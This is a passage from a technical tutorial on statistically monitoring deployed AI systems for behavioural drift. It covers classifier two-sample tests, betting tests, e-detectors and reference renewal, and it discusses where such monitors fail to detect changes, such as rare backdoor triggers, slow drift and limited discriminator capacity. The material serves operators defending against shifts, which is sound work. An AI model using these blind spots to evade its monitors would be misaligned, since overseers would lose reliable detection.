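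Shuffling the labels also removes the effect of overconfidence. The overconfident discriminator whose loss of 0.712 gave a negative bound would have an average loss of 0.754 with shuffled labels. The p-value for a loss as low as 0.712 is then about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Seldon's *Classifier* documents a drift detector in the software library Alibi Detect that uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test by default and offers a binomial test on the labels as an option. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect changes that leave the AUC at one half, for example if the current scores spread out towards both extremes. This generality reduces its power when one sample simply tends to score higher, which is the difference a discriminator is trained to produce.

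With enough outputs, any of these tests will detect a change too small to matter, so Chen and Lei allow a chosen tolerance, δ. Their null hypothesis is that the best possible AUC exceeds ½ by less than δ, and their test rejects it if the observed AUC is significantly above ½ + δ. The smallest δ that the test does not reject is a lower confidence bound on the excess AUC, the amount by which the best possible AUC exceeds ½. For the support assistant, with 1,000 held-out replies from each sample, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.012, and the 99% bound is 0.065 − 2.33 × 0.012, or about 0.037. The test would therefore raise an alarm if the operator had chosen a tolerance of 0.02, but not 0.05.

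### How much power accuracy loses

Statisticians have asked whether training a classifier is a wasteful way to test whether two samples come from different distributions, since classifying every output seems harder than answering one yes-or-no question. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) studies a case simple enough to solve, in which two Gaussian distributions have the same known covariance and may differ only in their means. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the samples with a flat boundary. It is trained on half of the data and tested on the other half.

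They compared the classifier test's power with the minimax power, the highest that any test can guarantee in the worst case. For a small difference in many dimensions, both depend in the same way on the sample size, the number of dimensions and the size of the difference, and the classifier test is worse only by a constant factor. Their derivation uses twice the correct variance for the test error. With the correct variance, the classifier test's signal is 1/√π, or about 0.56, times that of the best test, so it needs about 1.8 times as many examples for the same power. Some of this loss may come from splitting the data rather than from counting correct labels.

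Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, reached a similar conclusion for much broader classes of distribution, including discrete distributions and smooth densities. They proved that tests that reduce each score to a yes or a no can be optimal or nearly optimal in the worst case, although they had expected this to discard too much information. For discrete distributions, the classifier only has to compare how often each value occurs in the two training samples.

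These proofs ignore constant factors, so they are consistent with the support assistant needing nearly 50% more replies with accuracy than with the AUC. They also rely on specially constructed classifiers, and a neural network trained on long replies may be much further from optimal.

Gerber and colleagues also found that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for a test. The probability that an output is assigned to the current sample should differ as much as possible between the two distributions. It should also be close to 0 or 1 under both, because the fraction of outputs assigned to the current sample then varies less from one sample to another. If the two probabilities differ by s, the number of test outputs needed grows like 1/s² when the probabilities are moderate, but only like 1/s when they are small enough.

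Suppose an update adds a new phrase to 2% of replies, and the discriminator has learned to recognise it. Among 1,000 held-out replies from each sample, the discriminator labels the 20 replies with the phrase "current" and all the others "reference". It is right about 1,020 of the 2,000 replies, an accuracy of 51%, and the binomial test gives a p-value of 0.19, which is not significant. But if the phrase had nothing to do with the update, the probability that all 20 replies containing it came from the current sample would be less than one in a million. The operator should therefore compare how often the discriminator labels replies "current" in each sample, instead of only counting its correct labels.

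The same idea helps the support assistant less. Its discriminator can guess the source of each question at random or assign all questions to the reference sample, and its accuracy is 55% either way. The second rule assigns the label "current" less often. With 1,000 held-out replies from each sample, its result is 5.2 standard errors above chance, compared with 4.5 for the binomial test. An operator can choose the cut-off on the validation outputs by maximising the number of standard errors above chance instead of accuracy.

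### Permutation tests

When no formula gives the null distribution of a statistic, the operator can generate it by shuffling labels, provided all outputs are independent. If b of B shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.01 therefore needs at least 99 shuffles, and Ramdas and colleagues say that people usually run hundreds or thousands.

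Ramdas and colleagues distinguish two versions of the permutation test. In the first, the operator trains the discriminator once and shuffles only the labels of the held-out outputs, which tests whether that particular discriminator does better than chance. In the second, the operator shuffles all the labels, splits the data again and trains a new discriminator each time. This takes more computation and tests whether the training procedure produces discriminators that do better than chance. Ramdas and colleagues prefer the second version because it matches the null hypothesis more directly, but they have no formal analysis to support this preference and expect the results to differ little. For a large network, usually only the first version is practical, and it is valid as long as the held-out outputs were not used in training.

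Small classifiers take little compute to retrain, and retraining lets the operator avoid splitting the data. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the examples that leaves out about a third of them. Hediger and colleagues classify each example using only the trees that did not train on it. Because the resulting errors depend on one another in a complicated way, the researchers find the null distribution by repeatedly shuffling the labels and training a new forest each time.

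In one example from Hediger and colleagues, each sample contained 300 draws of five variables. The variables had the same means and variances in both samples, but the last two were correlated in the second sample. The test gave a p-value of 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles can produce. In their simulations, this version of the test was substantially more powerful than a forest trained on half of the data. An operator who represents replies by embeddings could use it directly. However, they also found that kernel tests, which need no classifier, can do better when a change mainly affects the dependence between variables.

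### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting similarly reduces the amount of data needed with other classifiers. The operator divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a discriminator on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every part has been scored once. Each discriminator trains on 80% of the data instead of half, and every output contributes to the test.

The results for the five parts are not independent, however. Any two of the discriminators share three quarters of their training data, and each discriminator scores outputs that the other four trained on. A formula that treats all the scores as independent may therefore give the wrong false-alarm rate.

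Chen and Lei proved that a simple correction is enough if training is stable, meaning that replacing a single training example changes the discriminator's scores by an amount that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√n. Methods based on averages over the data typically meet this condition easily, because each example contributes an amount of order 1/n. Chen and Lei compute the AUC within each part, so that they never compare scores from different discriminators, and average the results. If training is stable, this average is approximately normal and the randomness of the scored outputs outweighs that of the training, so the operator can estimate the variance within each part and average the estimates.

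They tested the method on a related problem, checking whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match reality, with logistic regression as the discriminator. When there was no difference to find, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gave these rates over 500 trials:

| Examples | Single split | Cross-fitting with five parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
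| 3,000 | 4.4% | 3.6% |

With 500 trials, each rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so all six are consistent with 5%. Cross-fitting was more powerful than a single split at every sample size.

Logistic regression is stable, but a large neural network may not be. Its scores can depend heavily on the random seed, and stability is hard to verify for a given network. Retraining under shuffled labels would avoid the need to assume stability, but with five parts and 200 shuffles it would take about 1,000 training runs. Seldon also offers cross-fitting, and applies its significance test to the pooled scores from all the parts without correcting for their dependence. An operator who uses this option should measure the false-alarm rate directly. If outputs are easy to generate, a single split with more data is simpler than either remedy.

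### Duplicates, repeated prompts and unequal samples

The binomial distribution applies only if the held-out outputs are independent of one another and of the training data. Duplicates can break this independence. Suppose a logging fault records some replies twice, so that 10% of the held-out replies have a copy in the training set. A discriminator that has memorised its training examples labels these correctly and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5, or 55%. The support assistant example gave the same accuracy after refusals rose by half, but here the distribution of replies has not changed.

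The operator can prevent this by removing repeated log entries before the split, but deleting all identical texts would discard too much. If the assistant gives the same stock reply to many customers, those repetitions are part of its behaviour, and the monitor should detect an increase in them as a shift.

Having several replies to each prompt causes a similar problem when the two samples come from different prompts, as they do with live traffic. Keeping all replies to a prompt on one side of the train/test split stops the discriminator from exploiting memorised prompts, but it still tends to be right or wrong about all of them together. If there are k replies to each prompt and the correlation between the discriminator's results on them is ρ, the variance of its accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the binomial value. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. A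 test on 2,000 replies is then only as precise as one on about 700 independent replies, and a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate using the binomial variance gives a rate of about 8%.

The simplest solution is to use one reply per prompt. Otherwise, the operator can shuffle labels by prompt, so that all replies to a prompt share a label. If the old and new versions answer the same prompts, the right shuffle is to swap the two labels within each pair at random.

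When the two samples differ in size, the cut-off should no longer be 50%. Suppose the support assistant's operator has 9,000 reference replies and only 1,000 current ones. Refusals have become more common, but a refusal in this pool still has only a 14% probability of being current. The probability is 8% for answers and 10% for questions. All three are below 50%, so the most accurate rule assigns every reply to the reference sample, which gives an accuracy of 90% and no information about the shift. Hediger and colleagues proved that when the class shares are unequal, no test based on the most accurate rule's labels can detect every possible difference, however much data it has.

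Their remedy is to move the cut-off from one half to the current sample's share of the training data, here 10%. The discriminator then assigns refusals to the current sample and everything else to the reference sample. It is wrong for 20% of the reference replies and 70% of the current ones. The average of the two error rates is 45%, the same as for samples of equal size, and it would be 50% if nothing had changed. The standard error of this average is

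½ √(e₀(1 − e₀)/n₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁),

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates for the two samples and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of held-out outputs. If the operator holds out half of each sample, the standard error is 0.0107, and the result is 4.7 standard errors below 50%.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 current replies. Even an unlimited number of reference replies would reduce the standard error only to 0.0102, so the operator should collect more current replies instead. The AUC needs no change of cut-off, because it compares one output from each sample at a time, but the smaller sample limits its precision in the same way.

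### Comparing the reference sample with itself

A control run applies the whole procedure to two samples known to come from the same source. If the discriminator separates them more often than expected by chance, the data or the procedure contains an error.

Rolph, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies*, used control runs to judge a generative model of electron showers, the cascades of particles that an electron sets off in a detector. They randomly split real showers into two halves and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. Its AUC was their baseline for a perfect generative model. They then trained a classifier to tell real showers from generated ones, and repeated both procedures with ten random splits.

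A network given the energy measured in every part of the detector separated real from generated showers with an average AUC of 0.597 ± 0.016. For a network given only summary features of each shower, the AUC was 0.624 ± 0.012. Since those features are calculated from the energies, the best possible discriminator on the energies must do at least as well. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it may also mean that the first network had not reached its optimum. A control run cannot reveal that kind of failure, because a discriminator that has learned nothing also passes it, so the operator needs to test with planted shifts as well.

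For a control run, the operator should divide the reference sample in the way that real samples arise, for example by comparing one approved week with another. Duplicates and replies to the same prompt then stay together, as they do in a real comparison. If the log contains duplicates and the operator assigns individual replies to the two halves at random, copies of a reply are as likely to have different labels as the same one. Memorising them then doesn't help the discriminator, so the control run looks normal although the real comparison would raise a false alarm. Comparing weeks also picks up ordinary variation in requests, so an alarm may come from a change in requests rather than a fault in the procedure. With a fixed list of prompts, the operator can rule this out by sending the list to the approved version twice.

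A few control runs are enough to expose a serious leak, since an average accuracy of 55% over ten runs of 2,000 held-out outputs each is very unlikely to arise by chance. Confirming a low false-alarm rate requires many more. If ten independent runs produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 independent runs without an alarm, and runs that reuse the same stored outputs are not fully independent. Most operators will therefore set the threshold with the formula or shuffled labels, and use control runs to check that the assumptions behind it hold.

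## Monitoring continuously while controlling false alarms

A threshold set for one comparison controls the false-alarm rate only for that comparison. Suppose an operator tests a fresh sample every day at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 0.79. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) notes that any fixed-sample test repeated over an unlimited stream will eventually raise a false alarm.

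Repeating a test as data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial that finds no effect in 100 participants, so the experimenters repeat the test with 200. The second test no longer has its stated false-alarm rate, because they ran it only after the first found no effect. A common way to check automated evaluators of language models is to repeat a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

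An operator could make the daily tests stricter over time. If the test on day t has a false-alarm rate of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), the rates add up to at most 0.05 however long the monitoring lasts. But by day 30 the rate is only 0.005%, and detecting the support assistant's rise in refusals with a power of 0.9 takes about 2,650 held-out replies, up from about 850. Each test also uses only one day's sample, so a shift too small to detect in that sample could go unnoticed for months.

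### Testing by betting

Testing by betting accumulates evidence without fixing the sample size in advance. The operator starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets on pairs, each containing one reference reply x and one current reply y. Before seeing pair t, the operator trains a network g on the earlier pairs only, with outputs between −q and q for some q below ½. The wealth then changes to

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + g(x_t) − g(y_t)).

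The limit on the outputs keeps the wealth positive. The wealth grows when the discriminator scores the reference reply higher than the current one, which a trained discriminator should do if the system has changed. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%.

For the support assistant, let g be 0.15 for answers, 0 for questions and −0.15 for refusals. An old answer paired with a new refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.30, and an old refusal paired with a new answer multiplies it by 0.70. After refusals have risen by half, the first combination makes up 15% of pairs and the second 8%. Averaged over all combinations, the logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.015 per pair. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the wealth reaches 20 after about 200 pairs.

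A network that has to learn the difference while the operator bets will do worse. If its average log gain is 0.01 per pair, the alarm comes after about 300 pairs. The standard deviation across runs is roughly 245 pairs if the bets are close to the best size.

Larger bets can be worse even when they are in the right direction. If g were 0.30 for answers and −0.30 for refusals, the average log gain would be −0.004, and the wealth would tend to shrink even though the assistant had changed. A common rule chooses the bet size that would have earned the most over all earlier rounds. Xu and colleagues object that the early rounds used a function learned from very little data, so their results are a poor guide to how well the current function will do. Their method leaves out one earlier pair at a time, learns the function from the others, and tests it on the omitted pair. It also reduces the bets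 while these estimates are uncertain. In their experiments, this gave more power than earlier betting rules, but the experiments used kernel functions, which take much less computation to refit than a neural network.

### Why the false-alarm guarantee holds

If the system has not changed, g has the same average output for reference and current replies, because g is a fixed function given all earlier pairs. The next factor therefore averages 1, and the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever bets the operator chooses. This would not hold if the operator trained g on a pair before betting on it, because g could then be fitted to the outcome that had already occurred.

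Now suppose the operator stops betting when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after T pairs if it never does. The decision to stop depends only on past results, so the expected final wealth is still 1. The final wealth is at least 1/α if there was an alarm and is never negative, so

1 ≥ (1/α) × P(alarm within T pairs).

The probability of a false alarm within T pairs is therefore at most α. This bound holds for every T, so it also holds for monitoring that never ends. This result is Ville's inequality, and it lets the operator check the wealth after every pair.

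### An auditing test with a tolerance

Deployed systems often change in ways that their operators would accept. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, therefore added a tolerance to a betting test. Their test sends each prompt to both a baseline model and the current model, and a scoring function converts each reply to a behaviour score between 0 and 1. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's, a small network φ, trained on earlier scores, gives the betting score

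S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The test multiplies its wealth by S for each prompt, or by the product of S over a batch, and then retrains φ on all the data so far. The tolerance ε is a neural net distance between the two models' score distributions, defined by the class of networks that φ belongs to.

The guarantee holds because the tolerance is defined using the same class of networks that is used for betting. If the distance is at most ε, no network in the class can make the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) exceed ε. The average numerator is then at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so S is at most 1 on average and Ville's inequality applies. Richter and colleagues describe the current wealth and the next betting score as independent, but this is not quite right because both depend on the earlier data. Taking the average of S given the earlier data provides the same guarantee without this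 assumption.

A tolerance slows detection, because dividing by exp(ε) subtracts ε from every log gain. For example, a tolerance of 0.0038 reduces an average log gain of 0.01 per pair to 0.0062, and the time to reach a wealth of 20 rises from 300 pairs to about 480. With a tolerance above 0.01, the wealth shrinks.

The test can miss a distance above ε even if the network learns well, because the average log gain can be much smaller than the distance. Richter and colleagues state that the test eventually detects any distance above ε if the network learns well enough, but this doesn't always hold. Suppose the behaviour score distinguishes the support assistant's three kinds of reply, and φ can range from −0.49 to 0.49. The neural net distance after the rise in refusals is then 0.098, but no choice of φ achieves an average log gain above about 0.016 before the tolerance is subtracted. With a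 tolerance of 0.05, the wealth would shrink even though the distance is almost twice the tolerance.

The operator can avoid this by making the charge proportional to the bet. If λ is a positive number chosen from past data and small enough to keep the factor positive, the wealth can be multiplied by

1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε).

This factor still averages at most 1 when the distance is within the tolerance. If φ's average difference exceeds ε, a small enough λ makes the wealth grow. In the same example, the wealth would reach 20 after about 800 pairs.

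### The toxicity and translation experiments

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, with a tolerance of zero. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on unsafe replies to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each model. All the models continued prompts designed to elicit toxic language, and Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier, scored the continuations.

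The test was run 48 times on each altered version, with up to 2,000 samples per run and a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%. For Llama 3, it detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When the test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples.

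They also compared their test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every batch of 25 samples:

| | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test, false alarms | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, false alarms | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |

These percentages represent at most two alarms in 24 runs. A test with a true rate of 5% would produce two or more about a third of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that repetition did harm. The calculation for daily tests and Li's 75% are much stronger evidence.

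For the tests with a tolerance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks that had no intended connection with toxicity, such as mathematics or converting code to text. All five versions became more toxic on average, and one became more toxic than a Llama 3 model deliberately trained to refuse less. The tolerances ranged from 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings, to 0.076, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the model trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run. The detection rate for each version fell as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from Llama 3.

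That agreement is consistent with the gap in the power claim. The researchers estimated distances from the geometric mean of the test's own betting factors, which reflects the average log gain rather than the difference in average output, so their estimates are probably below the true neural net distances.

In the translation experiment, the behaviour score was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. Giving Llama 3 worked examples in the prompt raised its mean BLEU from 0.168 to 0.177, and the resulting distance, 0.0072, served as the tolerance. The test then compared Llama 3, without examples, to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with a mean BLEU of 0.297. It detected the difference after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

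The result was different for larger models. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the mean for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave a tolerance of 0.0604. With that tolerance, the test found no difference between Llama 3 without examples and Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 samples, although Aya's mean of 0.123 was more than 50% higher. The prompting change used to set the tolerance had about as much effect as the change of model.

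Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor activated only by a rare prompt. It also needs a scoring function, and they consider measuring behaviours such as deception an open problem. The betting method itself does not require behaviour scores. The network can take several scores or an embedding of the whole reply, although it will usually need more data to learn from these inputs.

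### Setting a tolerance from harmless variation

A tolerance is easier to justify if it is based on changes the operator has already decided to accept. The operator can compare the approved system with itself on different servers, in different weeks or with slightly different sampling settings, and estimate the distance each time. The operator should then fix the tolerance near the upper end of these estimates before monitoring begins.

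Someone still has to judge which changes are harmless. The tolerance of 0.0038 comes from alternative sampling settings that raised the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, from 0.7 to 1.2, and the maximum length from 100 to 250 tokens. Many operators would want to know about such a change in a deployed product.

The estimate also depends on how much data the network is trained on. When Richter and colleagues used more samples, the estimated distances for two altered versions of Llama 3 kept rising until the data ran out. They therefore set the tolerance by averaging two estimates, one from a network trained on a single batch and one from a network trained on nearly as many samples as the test would use. Harmless variation can raise alarms more often than the chosen rate if the tolerance is below the true distance it produces, but a tolerance that is too high may cause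 the test to miss changes that matter. Running the test on planted shifts of known size, with the tolerance in place, shows which changes it would miss.

### Changes that come late

Wealth tends to shrink while the support assistant is unchanged. A fair bet leaves the average wealth unchanged, but a gain of 15% followed by a loss of 15% leaves the operator with 0.9775 of the original amount. If the operator keeps using scores of 0.15 and −0.15 during this time, the log wealth falls by about 0.014 per pair, and after 1,000 pairs the wealth is typically below a millionth. If refusals then rise by half, the wealth takes about 1,140 pairs to reach 20 instead of 200, because the operator has to recover the earlier loss first.

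Smaller bets during quiet periods reduce losses but also slow the response to a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay of a standard betting test can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They fix this by starting a new bet at every step and giving each a share of the initial wealth, with shares that sum to 1. The bet that starts just after the change has no losses from before it, although its initial share is small. Because the total wealth still starts at 1 and every bet is fair, the probability of ever raising a false alarm remains at most α.

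An e-detector starts every new bet with a full unit of wealth instead. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show that the sum of all these bets is easy to update. If L_t is the factor for pair t, the sum is

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1), starting from M_0 = 0.

If no change has occurred, the expected sum is at most the number of pairs so far. An alarm at a threshold A requires a sum of at least A, so the average time to a false alarm is at least A pairs. A false alarm will usually come eventually, but the operator can make false alarms rarer by raising A.

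This table gives the approximate delays for the support assistant if the operator always uses the same scores. The shares in the third column are proportional to k^(−1.1) for the bet that starts at pair k, as in one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations:

| Pairs before the change | Single bet, at most 5% chance of ever a false alarm | Restarts with shares, same guarantee | E-detector, at least 10,000 pairs per false alarm on average |
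|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 | 690 | 610 |
| 1,000 | 1,140 | 860 | 610 |
| 10,000 | 9,600 | 1,030 | 610 |

Restarting slows detection if the change comes early, but a monitor that runs for months is likely to need it. The detection delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this growth while limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the distributions before and after the change are known. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, the paper's restarting method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier betting methods when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations.

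For most operators, who can investigate an occasional false alarm, the e-detector is the better choice. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of its threshold. An operator who tests 300 pairs a day and accepts one false alarm a year on average needs a threshold of about 110,000, which raises the delay in the table from 610 pairs to about 770. A detector could meet that average and still often raise false alarms early, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for their version, the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m divided by the threshold. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) uses a related detector that takes the largest of the restarted bets instead of their sum and has the same bound on the average time to a false alarm.

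### Window length and reference renewal

An operator who tests each window of recent outputs separately has to choose the window's length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual changes. For example, if a fault produces a total variation distance of 0.10 for one day, a test on that day's outputs needs about 1,300 held-out replies to detect it with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.9. Over a 30-day window, the same fault produces a distance of only 0.0033, and the test would need more than a million replies. Running daily and monthly tests side by side covers both kinds of change, provided the two tests split the permitted false-alarm rate between them.

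The choice of reference window matters even more for slow drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, distinguishes fixed windows, growing windows that keep adding data, and sliding windows that move with the stream. Suppose the support assistant's refusals rise from 20% to 30% over 100 days, by 0.1 percentage points a day. The total variation distance between one week and the next is only 0.007, so an operator who compares consecutive weeks would need about 265,000 held-out replies to detect it. Every weekly comparison could pass while refusals rose by half. By day 100, a comparison with the original reference sample would show a distance of 0.10 and need only 1,300 replies to detect it.

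A growing reference hides change more gradually. If the operator adds each current sample to the reference, replies from after a shift eventually make up half of it. This halves the original distance between the reference and the current replies, so a test needs about four times as many replies to detect the shift. Liu and colleagues avoid this contamination by keeping the reference fixed.

A fixed reference also requires substantially less computation, as *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) notes in comparing both types for drift detection in online retail. A sliding reference is still useful for locating an abrupt change, because the distance rises when the change enters the current window and falls once the change has filled both windows.

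But a stored reference sample eventually runs out of new pairs. If the operator reuses the same 1,000 replies, the network can learn their chance peculiarities and win bets even when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues correct for this in a test that ranks each new output's score among the stored scores. They subtract a penalty proportional to the bet, based on how far the stored sample may differ from the distribution it came from. With 95% confidence, this difference is at most 0.043 for 1,000 stored scores and 0.014 for 10,000. For a frozen discriminator with an AUC of 0.565, the average rank moves by 0.065, so detection would take about 1,000 new replies with the smaller reference and 200 with the larger one. The 5% chance that the stored sample lies outside this margin raises the maximum false-alarm probability from 5% to 9.75%.

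A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems that learn after deployment. The operator should renew the reference after a planned update, or after investigating an alarm and accepting the change. Going without an alarm is a poor reason to renew it, because automatic renewal turns a fixed reference into a sliding one.

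The operator should also keep the original reference and compare every proposed replacement with it, because ten renewals that each accept a total variation distance of 0.03 could together move the system by 0.30. Each renewal resets the wealth to 1 and starts a new test with its own false-alarm probability, so an operator who wants to limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole year has to divide that limit among the tests.

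In a long-running monitor that uses behaviour scores, the scoring model may change, just as an embedding model may. Scoring both models' replies at the same time, as Richter and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem, but comparing new scores with stored ones does not. Li regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled examples and runs a second betting test on the gap between the scorer and the human labels. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these examples, so an alarm from this test points to the scorer. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the scorer, the method correctly identified the source of the change in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs, because the main test sometimes raised its alarm well before the second test had gathered enough evidence. The operator should therefore rescore the fixed examples often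 enough for the second test to gather evidence as quickly as the main one.

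## What a discriminator of limited capacity misses

A monitor accumulates evidence only about differences that its discriminator can represent, no matter how long it runs. A discriminator's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which people often measure by its number of parameters. Detecting the support assistant's rise in refusals takes very little capacity, because a rule with one score for each kind of reply captures the whole change. A network with millions of parameters can miss other changes, even after perfect training on unlimited data.

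### The capacity theorem

Arora and colleagues proved that every class of networks of limited size misses some large changes in distribution. They draw m outputs from the original system, which can have any distribution, and build a second system that returns only those outputs, each with probability 1/m. If m is at least about p/ε² times a logarithmic factor, no network with p parameters can give the two systems average scores that differ by more than ε. If the original system can produce vastly more than m outputs, the total variation distance between the two systems is close to 1, even though their neural net distance is at most ε.

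The proof counts discriminators:

1. Fix one discriminator before drawing the m outputs. Its average score on them is an ordinary sample mean, so the probability that it misses the true mean by more than ε shrinks exponentially as mε² grows.
2. Choose a finite set of networks, called a covering net, such that every permitted setting of the parameters is very close to a member of the set. The logarithm of the number of members is about p times a logarithmic factor.
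3. Add up the probabilities of a miss over all members. The total is small once mε² is somewhat larger than the logarithm of their number, which gives the p/ε².
4. Any other network has almost the same parameters as some member, and therefore almost the same scores, so the result extends to the whole class.

The argument is simpler if each parameter is a 16-bit number, because there are then at most 2^(16p) different discriminators and step 2 is unnecessary. A standard bound on sample means shows that about 5.5p/ε² outputs are enough. For a million parameters and an ε of 0.05, that is 2.2 billion replies. No such network could exceed 52.5% accuracy against a system confined to a suitable set of that many replies, although an ideal discriminator would almost never be wrong.

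More training data would not raise the 52.5% limit. The limit applies even to the best network in the class, with accuracy measured on the two full distributions, and more data does not add networks to the class. A larger held-out set could still show that an accuracy of 52% is better than chance, but only if training had found a network that accurate.

The theorem is a worst-case result, which shows that each class of networks has some change it can barely detect. In the proof, the second system produces every topic, error and habit of style in almost the same proportion as the first, but with less variety. Ordinary drift usually alters averages that a small network can compute, such as the length of replies or the share of refusals. The theorem therefore doesn't tell an operator how large a network must be to detect fine-tuning or quantization. Operators can estimate that size better by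 testing networks on planted shifts.

Among realistic faults, a loss of randomness most closely resembles the case in the proof. Suppose a bug in an image service restricts its random seed to 65,536 values, so that each prompt can produce only 65,536 different images. Each image is as good as before, and together they show the same mixture of scenes. For an ε of 0.05, the simplified bound covers only networks with up to about 30 parameters, so it does not rule out detection by a large network. A network that had memorised 10,000 of the new images would recognise about 14% of the held-out new ones and so reach 57% accuracy. In practice, a network that memorises individual images usually also learns chance patterns that mislead it on images it has not seen.

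### The birthday test for lost diversity

Searching for repeats is a simpler way to find this fault. In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday more than half the time, although there are 365 possible dates. If a system has N equally likely outputs, a sample of s outputs contains a repeat with probability of about

1 − exp(−s²/(2N)),

which reaches one half when s is about 1.18√N. For the image service with the faulty seed, about 300 images from one prompt are enough. For the system with 2.2 billion replies, which no network with a million 16-bit parameters could reliably recognise, the number is about 55,000.

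Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for mode collapse. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, describe mode collapse as a failure in which a generator produces sharp images that lack variation. Arora and Zhang drew a sample of generated images, used software to select the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates. They repeated this with new samples. If samples of size s contain duplicates about half the time, the generator can produce roughly s² distinct images or fewer.

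| Generator | Images | Sample size at which duplicates appear about half the time | Estimated number of distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, which also learns to map images back to random inputs | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The face generators learned from just over 200,000 photographs, so the DCGAN's output was less varied than its training data. The DCGAN had not just copied that data, because the training photographs closest to the duplicates clearly differed from them. The estimates are upper bounds, since better software for comparing images could only find more duplicates.

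Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs against discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, then levelled off. We would expect this growth from the capacity theorem if a generator keeps only as much variety as it needs to fool its discriminator. Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test, and they varied only the width of the discriminator's layers.

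A repeat can occur even when the number of possible outputs is large. If a system produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, 20 draws contain a repeat with probability 0.61. An operator would probably want to know about that fault too. More generally, if N equally likely outputs have a total probability of ρ, the exponent in the formula becomes −s²ρ²/(2N). Arora and Zhang's theorem has ρ instead of ρ², which overstates the chance of a repeat when ρ is well below 1.

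The test also depends on people recognising duplicates. Arora and Zhang could not apply it to variational autoencoders because the faces these models generated were too blurry to compare. When they tried it on generated bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. Such images made up 43 of the 900.

The test needs a further adjustment for text because assistants repeat stock replies even when they work as intended. If 2% of the approved assistant's replies are the same sentence, a sample of 1,000 replies contains about 20 copies, which form 190 matching pairs. The operator should therefore count matching pairs in the approved and current samples, both generated from the same prompts, and test whether the current sample has significantly more.

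### Discriminating and generalising

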